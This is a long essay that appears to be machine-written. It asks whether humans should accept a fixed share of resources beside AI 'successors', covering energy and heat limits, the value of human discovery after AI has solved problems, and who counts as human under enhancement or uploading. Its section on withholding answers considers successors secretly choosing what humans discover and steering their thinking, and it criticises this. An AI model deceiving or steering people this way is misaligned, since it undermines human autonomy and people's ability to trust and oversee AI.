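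McInnes, who named this limit the "light cage", put it at 300 light years, reached after 8,000 years of 1 percent annual growth, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). The distance matches the formula, but the time is longer than the table's 4,400 years because McInnes measured growth by the volume of space that people occupy, starting from a sphere the size of Earth. The formula also implies that slower-growing civilizations get further before they hit the limit, which is 3,000 light years away at 0.1 percent growth.

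Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, suggest that an advanced civilization might consume a star's mass directly, which could yield far more power than collecting its light. This would not extend growth by much. If energy use grew 2.3 percent a year, people who could fuse the Sun's hydrogen as fast as they liked would run out after about 2,260 years. Fusing the hydrogen in every other star within reach would add less than 1,000 years.

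Reaching the limit need not be a disaster. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes McInnes's view that a civilization at the light cage either collapses or deliberately checks its growth. But although the speed of light rules out exponential growth, the energy supply could still increase with the cube of time. Its growth rate after *t* years would be 3/*t*, or 0.15 percent a year after 2,000 years and 0.03 percent after 10,000. Between those dates the supply could rise as much as 125-fold. Nearly all the new energy would be at the frontier, so people in older settlements would see little of it unless they moved.

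### Heat

On Earth, heat would stop growth well before fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, to supply humanity for 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, the deuterium would last less than 900 years, and the planet would be too hot to live on long before then.

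Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat warms the planet until the outflow catches up. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate the warming as

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q* / (*S*(1 − *A*)))^(1/4) − 1],

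where *T*₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin (K), *Q* is the waste heat for each square metre of Earth's surface, *S* is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and *A* is the fraction that Earth reflects, about 0.3.

Waste heat is negligible today, at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. If it grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would match that figure in about 180 years. After 270 years it would warm the planet by 6 K, which Balbi and Lingam think might cause a global collapse of biodiversity. After 300 years the warming would be 12 K, and heat stress would make large regions uninhabitable for humans. After about 360 years it would be 42 K, and Earth could start to lose its oceans. These estimates leave out feedbacks such as melting ice, which would probably bring the dates forward.

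The source of the energy makes a difference. Fusion and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up. But most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway, and using it to run a computer first only delays the heat a little. Panels add heat only to the extent that they absorb light that Earth would have reflected. If panels reflect a fraction *A*ₛ of the light and people use power *P* for each square metre of the planet, the extra heat is

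*Q* = *P* × (*A* − *A*ₛ) / (1 − *A*ₛ).

Perfectly black panels would therefore add 30 percent as much heat as fusion plants of the same power, and panels as reflective as Earth would add none. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate that 12 K of warming corresponds to 6.9 × 10¹⁶ watts from sunlight or 2.2 × 10¹⁶ from other sources. At 2.3 percent annual growth, tripling the limit delays reaching it by only fifty years. But for people who intend to stop growing at some point, it triples the power they can use permanently.

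Balbi and Lingam write that a technological species can avoid overheating its planet by no longer increasing its energy use, or by moving much of that use into space or onto lifeless worlds. They also mention reducing the sunlight that reaches the planet, for instance with giant sunshades. A settlement that confined humans to Earth's surface would rule out most of these remedies. Giving humans the right to put up a sunshade, or to run heat-producing machinery on the Moon, would take almost nothing from successors and could let people on Earth live much better.

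### A million watts each

The heat limit still leaves a lot of room for growth. Shulman has estimated that capturing 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth would provide about a million watts per person, roughly 400 times present average use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If computers and robots became as efficient as biology, a million watts could run 50,000 brains' worth of AI, or 10,000 human-sized robots, for each person.

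At today's wages of $100 an hour, that much AI labour, working day and night, would be worth almost $50 billion a year to each person. This overstates the benefit, because someone with 49,999 expert assistants would gain little from another. But the labour would easily provide things that only the very rich can have now, such as a team of doctors who study a single patient, or a private tutor for each child.

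By Balbi and Lingam's formula, supplying eight billion people with a million watts each would warm the planet by about 4.6 K if the energy came from fusion. If it came from perfectly black solar panels, the warming would be about 1.4 K, and more reflective panels would reduce it further. Shulman's budget is therefore compatible with life on one planet, provided that most of the energy comes from sunlight.

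The wording of a settlement matters a great deal. A reserve that gave humans Earth and all its sunlight would permit an enormous rise in living standards, while one that fixed human energy use at its present level would prevent almost all of that rise, even if both covered the same territory. Successors would gain only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output from the second.

### Whether growth may as well stop now

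Even if physical limits would eventually end human growth, that is no reason to stop it today, just as the certainty of death is no reason to refuse treatment at thirty.

The level at which growth stops matters much more than how long growth lasts. Suppose human energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year until it matched the whole output of the Sun, then stopped growing. Growth would last 1,330 years, and for the remaining five billion years of the Sun's life, people could use about 2 × 10¹³ times as much energy as they do today. Almost everyone who ever lived in that society would be born after growth had ended. A short growing period is a reason not to build a society that works only while it grows, as Murphy says of present-day finance and pensions, but it is not a reason to settle for a low level of energy use.

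The argument would also apply to successors. If they expanded their energy use by 15 percent a year, they would need the Sun's entire output in about 200 years, and the speed of light would limit their growth some 40 years later. Nobody thinks this means they should stop growing now. A limit that everyone faces is no reason for one party to stop first. Successors growing at that rate would start competing for the Sun's output within a few generations, so humans who wanted a share would need an early agreement.

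It also matters who decides whether growth stops. Many societies might choose to stop, as Mill hoped people would, and might then use only modest amounts of energy. Haqq-Misra and colleagues compare ten scenarios for human civilization a thousand years from now. In nine of them, annual energy use stays below the level the researchers assign to a civilization using all the energy available to its planet. The tenth, in which AI expands through the Solar System, exceeds that level. In one of the nine, called "Golden Age", people can obtain resources from Venus to Neptune while using only about a third more energy than today. In another, people use a twentieth of the energy they use now.

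The team built these scenarios to be internally consistent and different from one another, so the nine-out-of-ten figure isn't a probability. But the scenarios show that people could spread widely without using much more energy, and that a civilization could last a long time without constant growth. This weakens the case for capping human energy use, because successors gain little from a cap if humans are likely to stop increasing their use anyway, and the cap takes away something humans want if they would rather continue.

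### Growth without more energy

People in a reserve with a fixed energy supply might still get steadily richer by using it more efficiently. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year, and Murphy attributes about 2 points of this to energy growth and 1 to a fall in the energy needed for each dollar of output. The energy needed per dollar could keep falling after energy growth had ended.

Efficiency gains in ordinary machines won't continue for long. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the best possible efficiency for white light. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) predicts that information technology will speed up such gains only until they reach saturation. Most later growth would have to come from things that need little energy, such as art, counselling, games and better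 software.

Murphy thinks economic growth without growth in energy use would stall too. If half the economy depended on physical resources when energy use stopped growing, and total output still rose tenfold each century, the physical share would fall to 5 percent after one century and 0.5 percent after two. Food and energy would then cost almost nothing, which Murphy finds absurd because one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price.

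Critics of this argument point out that air is also vital and limited, and nobody has cornered the market in it. Farming is another counterexample, since in rich countries it has shrunk from most of the economy to a percent or two, though people need food as much as ever. Energy's share of the economy could also shrink if a reserve had enough to satisfy everyone's physical needs. If people always wanted more than the reserve could supply, the price would stay high and Murphy would be right. But Murphy accepts that innovation and "qualitative development" can continue after the economy stops growing, and much of what people want from development is of this kind.

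Karnofsky (2021), in *This Can't Go On*, describes a much more distant limit. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concludes that growth will have to slow, or speed up until it hits its limits, unless some catastrophe ends it first.

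Some readers objected that creativity could keep making life better without using more material. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky grants that this is possible in theory. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that one person for every atom in the galaxy lives a year made up entirely of such seconds. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach this total in about 9,150 years. For that growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky thinks that anything like this would require people to re-engineer human experience, and that once they knew how, they would probably approach the limit quickly instead of improving by 2 percent a year.

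This is a convincing case against 10,000 years of exponential growth, but it has little bearing on whether humanity should be given a fixed reserve. Open-ended development could continue with gains that slow every century, and a thousandfold improvement in human life would be worth having even if a further thousandfold improvement were impossible.

### The energy cost of thinking

If people's lives came to depend mostly on computation, the amount of thinking that a fixed energy supply could support would be one of the main limits on development. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat of at least

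*E* = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Bostrom's estimate that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second then gives a minimum of about 0.3 milliwatts for each mind, if every operation erases one bit. A brain uses about 70,000 times as much.

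The table shows how many minds' worth of computation different energy supplies could run per person, if all the energy went to computation for eight billion people.

| Human energy supply | Watts per person | Minds per person at a brain's efficiency | Minds per person at Landauer's bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present energy use | 2,500 | 125 | 9 million |
| Shulman's estimate for Earth | 1 million | 50,000 | 3.5 billion |
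| Whole output of the Sun | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁰ |

Even present energy use could support a lot of thinking, but people can gain only once from raising efficiency to Landauer's bound. Going from a brain's efficiency to the bound is equivalent to about 480 years of growth in energy use at 2.3 percent a year. The bound falls with temperature, so a colder computer could do more with each joule, but on Earth refrigeration would use up the energy saved. Reversible computers might avoid much of this limit, because the bound applies only when a computer erases information, and in principle they could do most of their work without erasing any. They would have to run slowly to save much energy, though, and correcting their errors would still involve some erasure.

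Knowledge may also become harder to gain. Karnofsky's *One Cold Link* introduces a paper by the economist Charles Jones on long-run economic growth. In Jones's theory, living standards rise because people find new ideas, but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Steady exponential growth therefore needs ever more researchers. If the number of researchers stayed fixed, knowledge would keep growing without limit, but more and more slowly.

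How slowly knowledge would grow depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a reserve could never support more researchers, and each time people there doubled their productive knowledge, the next 1 percent gain took eight times as much work. If the first doubling took 35 years, the second would take 280 years, the third 2,240 and the fourth nearly 18,000. If the work only doubled each time, the fourth doubling would take 280 years. In the first case, progress would feel almost like stagnation within a few centuries, while people in the second would go on noticing it for much longer.

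### What evidence would settle the matter

Engineers could answer part of the question by finding out how close a working computer can get to Landauer's bound. If useful thought always takes about as much energy as a brain uses, a reserve fixed at present energy use could support about 210 years of growth in computation at 2.3 percent a year, starting from one mind's worth per person. If computers can reach the bound, it could support almost 700 years. Practical reversible computing would allow still more growth and would greatly strengthen the claim that people can flourish within a fixed share.

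Climate scientists could study how much power use Earth can tolerate. Balbi and Lingam's model treats the planet as a single point with a fixed reflectivity, and they call for more sophisticated models that include how climate and technology affect each other. Such work could show whether a one-planet reserve can safely give each person a million watts or only a fraction of that. Economists could study how much harder research becomes as a field matures, although the record so far covers only a few centuries and only human researchers.

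It is harder to find out how much better a human life can get. Nobody has ever had a million watts, so nobody knows whether the last 900,000 would matter much to them. People with Earth's sunlight at their disposal could find out by trying it, while people in a reserve fixed at present energy use would have to rely on their successors' assurance that they weren't missing much.

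## What human discovery is worth when machines already know the answers

Humans could learn much more before reaching physical limits, but by then successors might have answered every question a human could think of. People could get better medicine and faster ships by asking for them instead of doing research. A defender of the fixed reserve could argue that human science would then be only a hobby, which wouldn't justify setting aside stars.

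Most science needs far less energy than a star produces. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, less than a hundred-thousandth of the energy humanity uses, and mathematicians need little more than time and one another. Even a reserve at today's scale could support such work. Human discovery would justify these resources even if its value were modest, so the objection succeeds only if discovery has almost no value when machines already know the answer.

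### What a late proof still has

Suppose a mathematician works for months and proves a theorem that a machine proved last year. An original discovery would have given her at least four goods: being first, understanding why the theorem is true, using her skill on something hard, and learning about herself, for instance how long she can stay with a problem that seems hopeless. How much of this she keeps depends on what she knew about the machine's proof.

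| Good | She doesn't know the proof exists | She knows but hasn't looked | She has read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Being first | Gone, without her knowing | Gone | Gone |
| Understanding | Full | Full | Full, if she can follow it |
| Skill against difficulty | Full | Most of it | Little |
| Learning about herself | Full | Most of it | Little |

After a machine has made a discovery, a person can still be the first human to make it. A helicopter landed on the summit of Everest in 2005, but hundreds of people still climb the mountain each year, and climbers keep separate records for ascents without bottled oxygen. Similarly, someone could be the first human to prove a theorem. But that title is worth having only if other people care about it and can check that the winner kept to the rules.

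Knowing that a proof exists makes it easier to find one, even without reading it. A chess player who knows that a position contains a forced win will find it more often than one who meets the same position in a game. A mathematician working on an open question has to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and may spend years on the wrong one. Once she hears which way the machine settled the question, she no longer has to make that choice.

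Of the things that make discovery valuable, understanding is the least diminished when machines already know the answers. For more than two thousand years, students have worked out why Pythagoras's theorem is true, and their understanding is no worse because Euclid understood it before them. But this is a weak reason to value discovery itself, since a clear explanation might give people the same understanding with much less effort.

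### Why difficulty might be worth choosing

Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but accepts a rule against carrying it there because the rule makes golf possible. Suits imagines a Utopia in which machines meet every need and store the answer to every scientific question. People who like research treat it like a crossword and refuse to look up the solutions. By this definition, a mathematician is playing a game if she knows a machine has a proof and chooses not to read it. If she has never heard of the proof, she isn't playing, because she thinks the obstacles are necessary.

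Thomas Hurka, in "Games and the Good" (2006), explains why such a game could be worth playing. Success in a good game is difficult, and a difficult task usually requires people to fit many steps together toward one aim. Hurka compares this with scientific knowledge, where a principle that explains many facts is worth more than a list of them. The golfer's goal is trivial, so all the value comes from the process. In the reply published with Hurka's paper, John Tasioulas gives more weight to play itself. On that view, the mathematician's months would be well spent if she enjoyed them in the right spirit.

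Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) gives a more exact test. An achievement needs a difficult process that competently causes a product. Difficulty means effort, and competence means having some grasp of what one is doing, so lucky guesses and copying don't count. Most of the value comes from using one's will and reason. The late proof passes easily, since it took as much effort and understanding as it would have without machines. But Bradford also thinks that a valuable product makes an achievement better, and the late proof adds nothing to what anyone can look up. Hurka's account better handles the worry that, if effort is what counts, the mathematician could improve her achievement by working on one leg, because standing on one leg adds strain without making the reasoning richer.

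John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021) worry about an "achievement gap", in which machines produce good results for which no human deserves much credit. The machine's original proof falls into this gap. The mathematician deserves credit for her own proof, but only partial credit if she asked the machine for the key step. The gap also matters in ordinary work, where many people find most of their achievements.

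Suits had doubts about this Utopia. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper fears that people who realized they were only playing games would decide that their lives weren't worth living. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) takes up the same fear for a "solved world", where technology is so advanced that no practical task needs human effort. People could still set themselves artificial purposes. They might also have purposes that no machine could fulfil for them, such as keeping up a tradition, or doing something because a friend wants *them* to do it. If the mathematician's colleagues want a proof that a human found, the machine can't supply one.

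Together, these theories support the view that a late discovery keeps much of its value but loses its contribution to a shared stock of knowledge. Scientists may reasonably consider this a big loss. But a late discoverer can still have all the things that Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, lists as common to mathematicians and biologists: the pursuit of understanding, the excitement when a new pattern emerges, and long hours for small advances that sometimes end in frustration.

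However, the value of difficulty is a weak argument for expansion on its own, because a challenge can be hard without requiring more territory. Go, a board game in which players surround areas of the board with stones, allows about 94 quadrillion different games in the first seven moves alone. People who want to study other stars in person have a better case for expansion.

### Go and chess

Go players have had machines that play better than any human for ten years. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and professionals began to study with similar programs soon after.

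In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one chosen by KataGo, a superhuman Go program. A move as good as KataGo's scored 100, and one that left the player's chance of winning two percentage points lower scored 98. The average score changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

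Players did more than memorize the machine's moves. About 60 percent of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that nobody in the records had played before. Players also got better at choosing new moves. Before superhuman AI, the first move that made a game differ from all earlier ones scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after allowing for differences between players and stages of the game. After superhuman AI arrived, the gap was about 0.1.

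This is a before-and-after comparison, so something else might have changed in 2016. A natural experiment in the South Korean army makes that less likely. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that army players without access to the new programs did not significantly improve, while players with access did. It also cites evidence that younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

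Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, finds a less dramatic change across 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. The mix of opening moves shifted abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change then fell back to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. The two results are compatible because Beheim mostly tracks the first two moves, where there was little left to find, while Shin and colleagues look at the first sixty.

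Beheim's study also illustrates the fourth good. Some of the programs learned Go without seeing any human games, yet they ended up with many of the openings that humans had settled on over the centuries. Human players learned from this how well they had done, which they could not have found out about themselves without a machine that had better answers.

People have kept playing as well. Beheim's figures show about 2,400 recorded games a year between 1992 and 2015, and more than 3,500 a year since, although the database covers only high-level play and may have become more complete. In chess, *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* reports a rating of more than 3,600 for the program Stockfish, against 2,839 for the highest-rated human in August 2025. At that gap, the human would expect to score about one point in 80 games. Yet the website Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth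 member in December 2022, 25 years after a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, but so many people wouldn't have joined if computers had made the game pointless.

Some of the best players still felt they had lost something important. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 because of AlphaGo, and The Decoder contrasts this with Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, who find chess programs instructive. In an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted on a chess forum by towforce (2026), Lee recalls learning Go as an art and says, "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." The same article reports that even top players don't understand all of the machines' moves. Mathematicians may soon also have answers they don't understand.

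Players have also found ways to keep the machines interesting as opponents. Kwon (2026) reported in the newspaper *Segye Ilbo* that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Suits would see this as people adjusting an obstacle until it was worth trying to overcome.

### Mathematics and decompilation

Go may be a poor guide to science. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that Go is a contest between people, who can keep competing however strong the machines get. But mathematics accumulates, and once somebody proves a theorem, it stays proved. djbinder writes that over a few months of 2026, AIs and humans with heavy AI assistance solved dozens of open problems. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem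 of all.

In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given one model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 percent of these are full solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only ten came with the prompts and a summary of what the model had tried. Mathematicians therefore received hundreds of proofs but very little about the false starts that usually teach people how to find the next proof.

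Mathematicians disagree about whether to be grateful for the release of the 372 papers. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned it, saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) compares this to G. H. Hardy asking who had told the self-taught Ramanujan to prove all those strange identities. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all the papers could do many new things with them, and thinks this is a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. If AI successors could apply every idea better than humans, human understanding would be valuable only for its own sake.

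The supply of good problems is another worry. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), says that people are now using up good open problems without replacing them. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Before AI efforts like these, solving problems was slower and more sociable. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Paul Erdős's open problems. Over twenty months, 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved", some because a reader had found an old proof. Bloom hoped that clearing away the obscure problems would leave a core that showed the limits of human knowledge.

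Hobbyists who decompile video games have had a worse experience. They start with a finished game and reconstruct source code that produces it, which used to take a team of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that decomp.dev, the website that tracked their progress, announced in October 2026 that it was closing. Its administrator said that AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". Outsiders were copying half-finished human projects and having AI complete them, and it had become impossible to track which projects humans were leading. A progress counter that once motivated volunteers had become "a hollow numbers game". *AI game ports divide preservation communities* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that the site disabled its public index but will keep its records of existing projects.

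Decompilation seems to have suffered because it lacked two protections that Go has. Each game of Go is a new problem, while a video game needs decompiling only once. Tournament officials can also stop Go players from using a computer, but nobody could tell whether a person or a machine had written decompiled code. Research mathematics also lacks both protections, so decompilation is probably a better guide to its near future than Go.

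Parts of mathematics are closer to Go, though. Every year more than 600 teenagers from over 100 countries compete in the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving problems whose answers the organizers already have. Contestants still value the medals. Adults could hold their own contests, with harder problems, months to solve them, and supervision strict enough that everyone trusted the results. This would preserve skill, but it wouldn't restore the feeling of adding to what is known.

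### Withholding, answering on request or publishing

Successors who wanted human inquiry to continue might withhold some of their answers, as people hide the solution from a friend who is enjoying a puzzle.

Withholding medical answers so that humans could discover them would be monstrous. About 60 million people die each year, so keeping back a treatment that could prevent 1 percent of those deaths would allow 600,000 preventable deaths a year. It would also breach the right to share in the benefits of scientific progress, which human rights law recognizes. Withholding answers is more tempting in pure mathematics, but successors would have to judge which answers humans will never need, and that is hard to predict. Hardy took pride in the uselessness of number theory, which now protects online payments.

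When successors withhold answers secretly, the mathematician in the first column of the table keeps nearly everything, but only because she is wrong about what her work contributes. If she would be dismayed to learn the truth, her satisfaction depends on a deception. Successors who chose what humans could discover would also choose what humans thought about, and might steer whole generations without anyone noticing. They could have good reason to withhold a few things, such as instructions for making a plague, but they could say so openly.

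Giving answers on request treats people more like adults. A patient can ask for the cure, and a mathematician can leave the proof unread. But if one of a thousand people enjoying an open question asks for the answer and posts it online, that spoils the problem for the other 999 without their consent. They could follow the example of Go players, who study with machines at home but play tournaments without them. A mathematical society might reserve a list of problems for twenty years. Members would promise not to ask for the answers, and anyone with a practical need could get them in confidence. Because humans would make and enforce the rule themselves, it would restrict their choices much less than a decision by successors to keep the same answers secret.

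Publishing everything gives successors the least control over what humans may know, but they would still have influence because nobody could read it all. If successors released a million theorems a day, whoever wrote the summaries and ranked the results would largely decide which ones people studied. People would also benefit unequally. In July 2026, according to the *Seoul Shinmun* (2026), Lee Sedol said that AI had widened the gap between Go players because the strongest ones made better use of it. Publishing everything without providing teachers might have the same effect on human science.

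The best default seems to be for successors to share answers only on request and publish a catalogue of the questions they have settled. The catalogue would reveal that those questions have answers, but without it people couldn't know what to ask for. Dangerous information would need an exception, and successors should announce urgent discoveries, such as cures, without waiting to be asked.

### What would show that human inquiry is alive

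The mathematical evidence covers only months, while a doctorate takes about five years. Most of today's mathematicians will probably continue for a while out of habit or because it is their job. The number of young people who take up mathematics will be more informative, especially where they get no salary or public credit for research. If that number fell by 90 percent within a generation, those who think it is very valuable for humans to discover what machines already know would have to explain why so few people wanted to do it.

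Publication counts alone could mislead, because people might keep publishing while machines did all the thinking. Researchers could test for this by asking mathematicians, in a supervised room without computers, to explain a machine's proof and then extend it to a case they hadn't seen. If scores rose over the years, as the quality of human moves did in Go, people would be learning from the machines. If people published more but scored worse, publication counts would be becoming as poor a measure of human understanding as decomp.dev's progress counter.

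An experiment could also compare the three policies. Successors, or an AI company today, might randomly divide several hundred similar open problems into three groups. With the participants' consent, they would publish the answers to the first group, provide answers to the second on request and seal the answers to the third for ten years. Researchers could then measure how many people worked on each group, how well they understood the results and how many new questions they raised. In the second group, how often people asked for answers and how long they tried first would show how much they valued finding out for themselves.

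## Whether enhancement and uploading erase the line between humans and successors

People might decide to become more like the machines so they can understand the machines' answers or just keep up. Every division discussed so far depends on telling humans from successors, which may no longer be possible once people add computers to their brains or upload their minds. Baum and Owe set such cases aside, but anyone drawing up a real settlement would have to decide who is entitled to the human share.

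### Three rules for who counts as human

The simplest rule reserves the share for one biological species. In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar defines a species as a set of beings who can normally reproduce with each other and want to, according to Bronstein's *Book review* (2010). A second rule covers people alive now and everyone descended from them, by birth or by copying.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers a third rule, defining the future of humanity as all the later developments and minds that "originate as the modern human civilization". That future may contain no biological humans, and many of its minds may never have been human. But the rule excludes very alien AIs unless people inside the tradition would, on reflection, endorse them as a good part of humanity's future.

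The table applies the three rules to four cases. The last is an AI that a couple brings up alongside their children.

| Case | Species | Descent | Endorsement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person with a brain implant | In | In | In |
| Upload | Out | In | Probably in |
| Upload's edited copy | Out | In, however large the edits | Depends on the edits |
| AI raised in a human family | Out | Out, unless upbringing counts as descent | In, if people accept it |

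The species rule gives the clearest answers, but some of them are harsh. A woman who uploaded to escape a fatal disease would lose her place even if she remembered her whole life and still called her sister every week. Bronstein adds that Agar's definition may become obsolete if most reproduction happens in a petri dish. He suggests treating a species as a group engaged in "a common act of social reproduction". If that means bringing up new members and passing a culture on to them, the AI raised in a family might belong too.

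Under the descent rule, no one ever loses their claim, so an upload's copy could change until it had nothing in common with any human and still have one. One person could also make a billion copies in an afternoon and claim a billion shares. If learning from human writing counts as descent, today's language models qualify, and so would most successors.

The endorsement rule handles the edited copy best. People would probably accept a copy with a better memory and reject one that no longer cared about anybody. But the rule is circular, because we need to know who is inside the tradition before we can ask what they endorse. A settlement could avoid this by starting with everyone alive when it took effect and letting them admit others. It would also need to protect members from expulsion, since majorities have often denied that unpopular minorities were fully human. Successors would also have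 a motive to persuade members to admit successors.

### Dignity without pedigree

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) argues that moral status doesn't depend on species or ancestry. He distinguishes dignity as a right to basic respect from dignity as excellence of character, and thinks posthumans could have both. He argues that dignity consists in what we are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin".

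Bostrom is replying to writers who fear that enhancement would degrade people or lead to war. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama worries that unenhanced people would lose status if enhanced people gained it. Bostrom answers that Western societies have extended full moral status to women, people without property and non-white people without taking it from anyone. Another fear is that posthumans and ordinary humans would become two hostile species. Bostrom thinks a continuum of differently modified people is much more likely, and points out that the tallest 90 percent of people could already gang up on the shortest 10 percent but don't.

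A continuum between humans and successors helps peace but makes it harder to draw a boundary. *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* (2024) adopts a definition of posthumans as beings "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards", which allows for many ambiguous cases. Any cut-off would separate people who were almost exactly alike, giving one a share of a star and the other nothing.

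Under Bostrom's argument, people who change themselves keep their rights, but the argument can't determine who shares in the reserve, because successors could have dignity too. It also raises the awkward question of why there should be a *human* share at all. If pedigree doesn't matter, a share that people hold because of their ancestry looks a bit like an aristocrat's estate. The best reply is probably that particular people have claims based on what they already have, what others promised them or what they lost, as any group of persons might.

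Personal identity matters little to this argument, because a posthuman has the same dignity whether or not it is the same person as some earlier human. But a right to improve yourself isn't worth much if the process kills you, so identity matters a great deal to anyone using the freedom that Bostrom defends.

### Whether an upload is the same person

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper, Chalmers divides the question of whether a person would survive uploading into whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

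Chalmers imagines replacing a brain piece by piece with circuits that do exactly what the old parts did, so that the person behaves as before throughout. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing some tiny part, perhaps one neuron, would have to extinguish it. If it faded gradually, the person would at some point have badly degraded experience but sincerely report that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably survive.

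A conscious upload might still be someone else, much as an identical twin is. Suppose a computer copies Dave's mind and leaves his brain intact. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. It seems natural that BioDave is the original and keeps Dave's possessions and friends. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the brain exists, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would make him Dave.

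Suppose instead that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single step seems enough to turn him into someone else, so the fully uploaded Dave should still be Dave. If so, it is hard to see why doing the same thing in an hour, or all at once, would kill him.

These arguments conflict, and the main theories of identity disagree about them. Biological theories require the brain or organism to survive, so they usually count uploading as death. Psychological theories require the right continuity of memories and other mental states, so they usually count it as survival. On closest-continuer theories, the answer depends on whether a better candidate, such as the original body, still exists. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 percent leaned towards survival in the similar case of a teletransporter that rebuilds people from new matter, and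 31 percent towards death. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but would hesitate to undergo a procedure that destroyed the brain and built a copy.

Chalmers extends the argument to enhancement. He thinks a person survives if their mind changes one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage, even if the final mind works in a completely different way. So someone could remain the same person while becoming as alien as any successor. Our children, by contrast, are human like us but are different people.

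Personal identity and membership of humanity are therefore separate questions, and which one matters depends on the kind of settlement. If each person owns a share, we need to know whether DigiDave is Dave, or at least how to divide Dave's property between DigiDave and BioDave. Dividing one share among all the copies would also remove the advantage of making a billion of them. We need to know only whether DigiDave belongs to humanity if humanity holds its share in common.

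### Reasons to refuse

Agar defends moderate enhancement, which keeps people near the present limits of human ability, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond those limits. His main argument in *Humanity's End* is that different species may properly value different things. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) sets out this argument, starting from the premise that people should pursue what honours or promotes their values. It adds that radical enhancement may create beings of another species, whose ways of life may have no value for humans. It concludes that people shouldn't pursue radical enhancement, at least until its defenders can show that this won't happen.

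An obvious objection is that people could adopt the new point of view. Ten-year-olds see little to envy in most adult conversation, but that is no reason to stop growing up. Agar replies that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures. An example he gives elsewhere is a more persuasive reply. Most parents would be horrified to learn that they will soon stop caring about their children, and hearing that they won't mind by then wouldn't console them.

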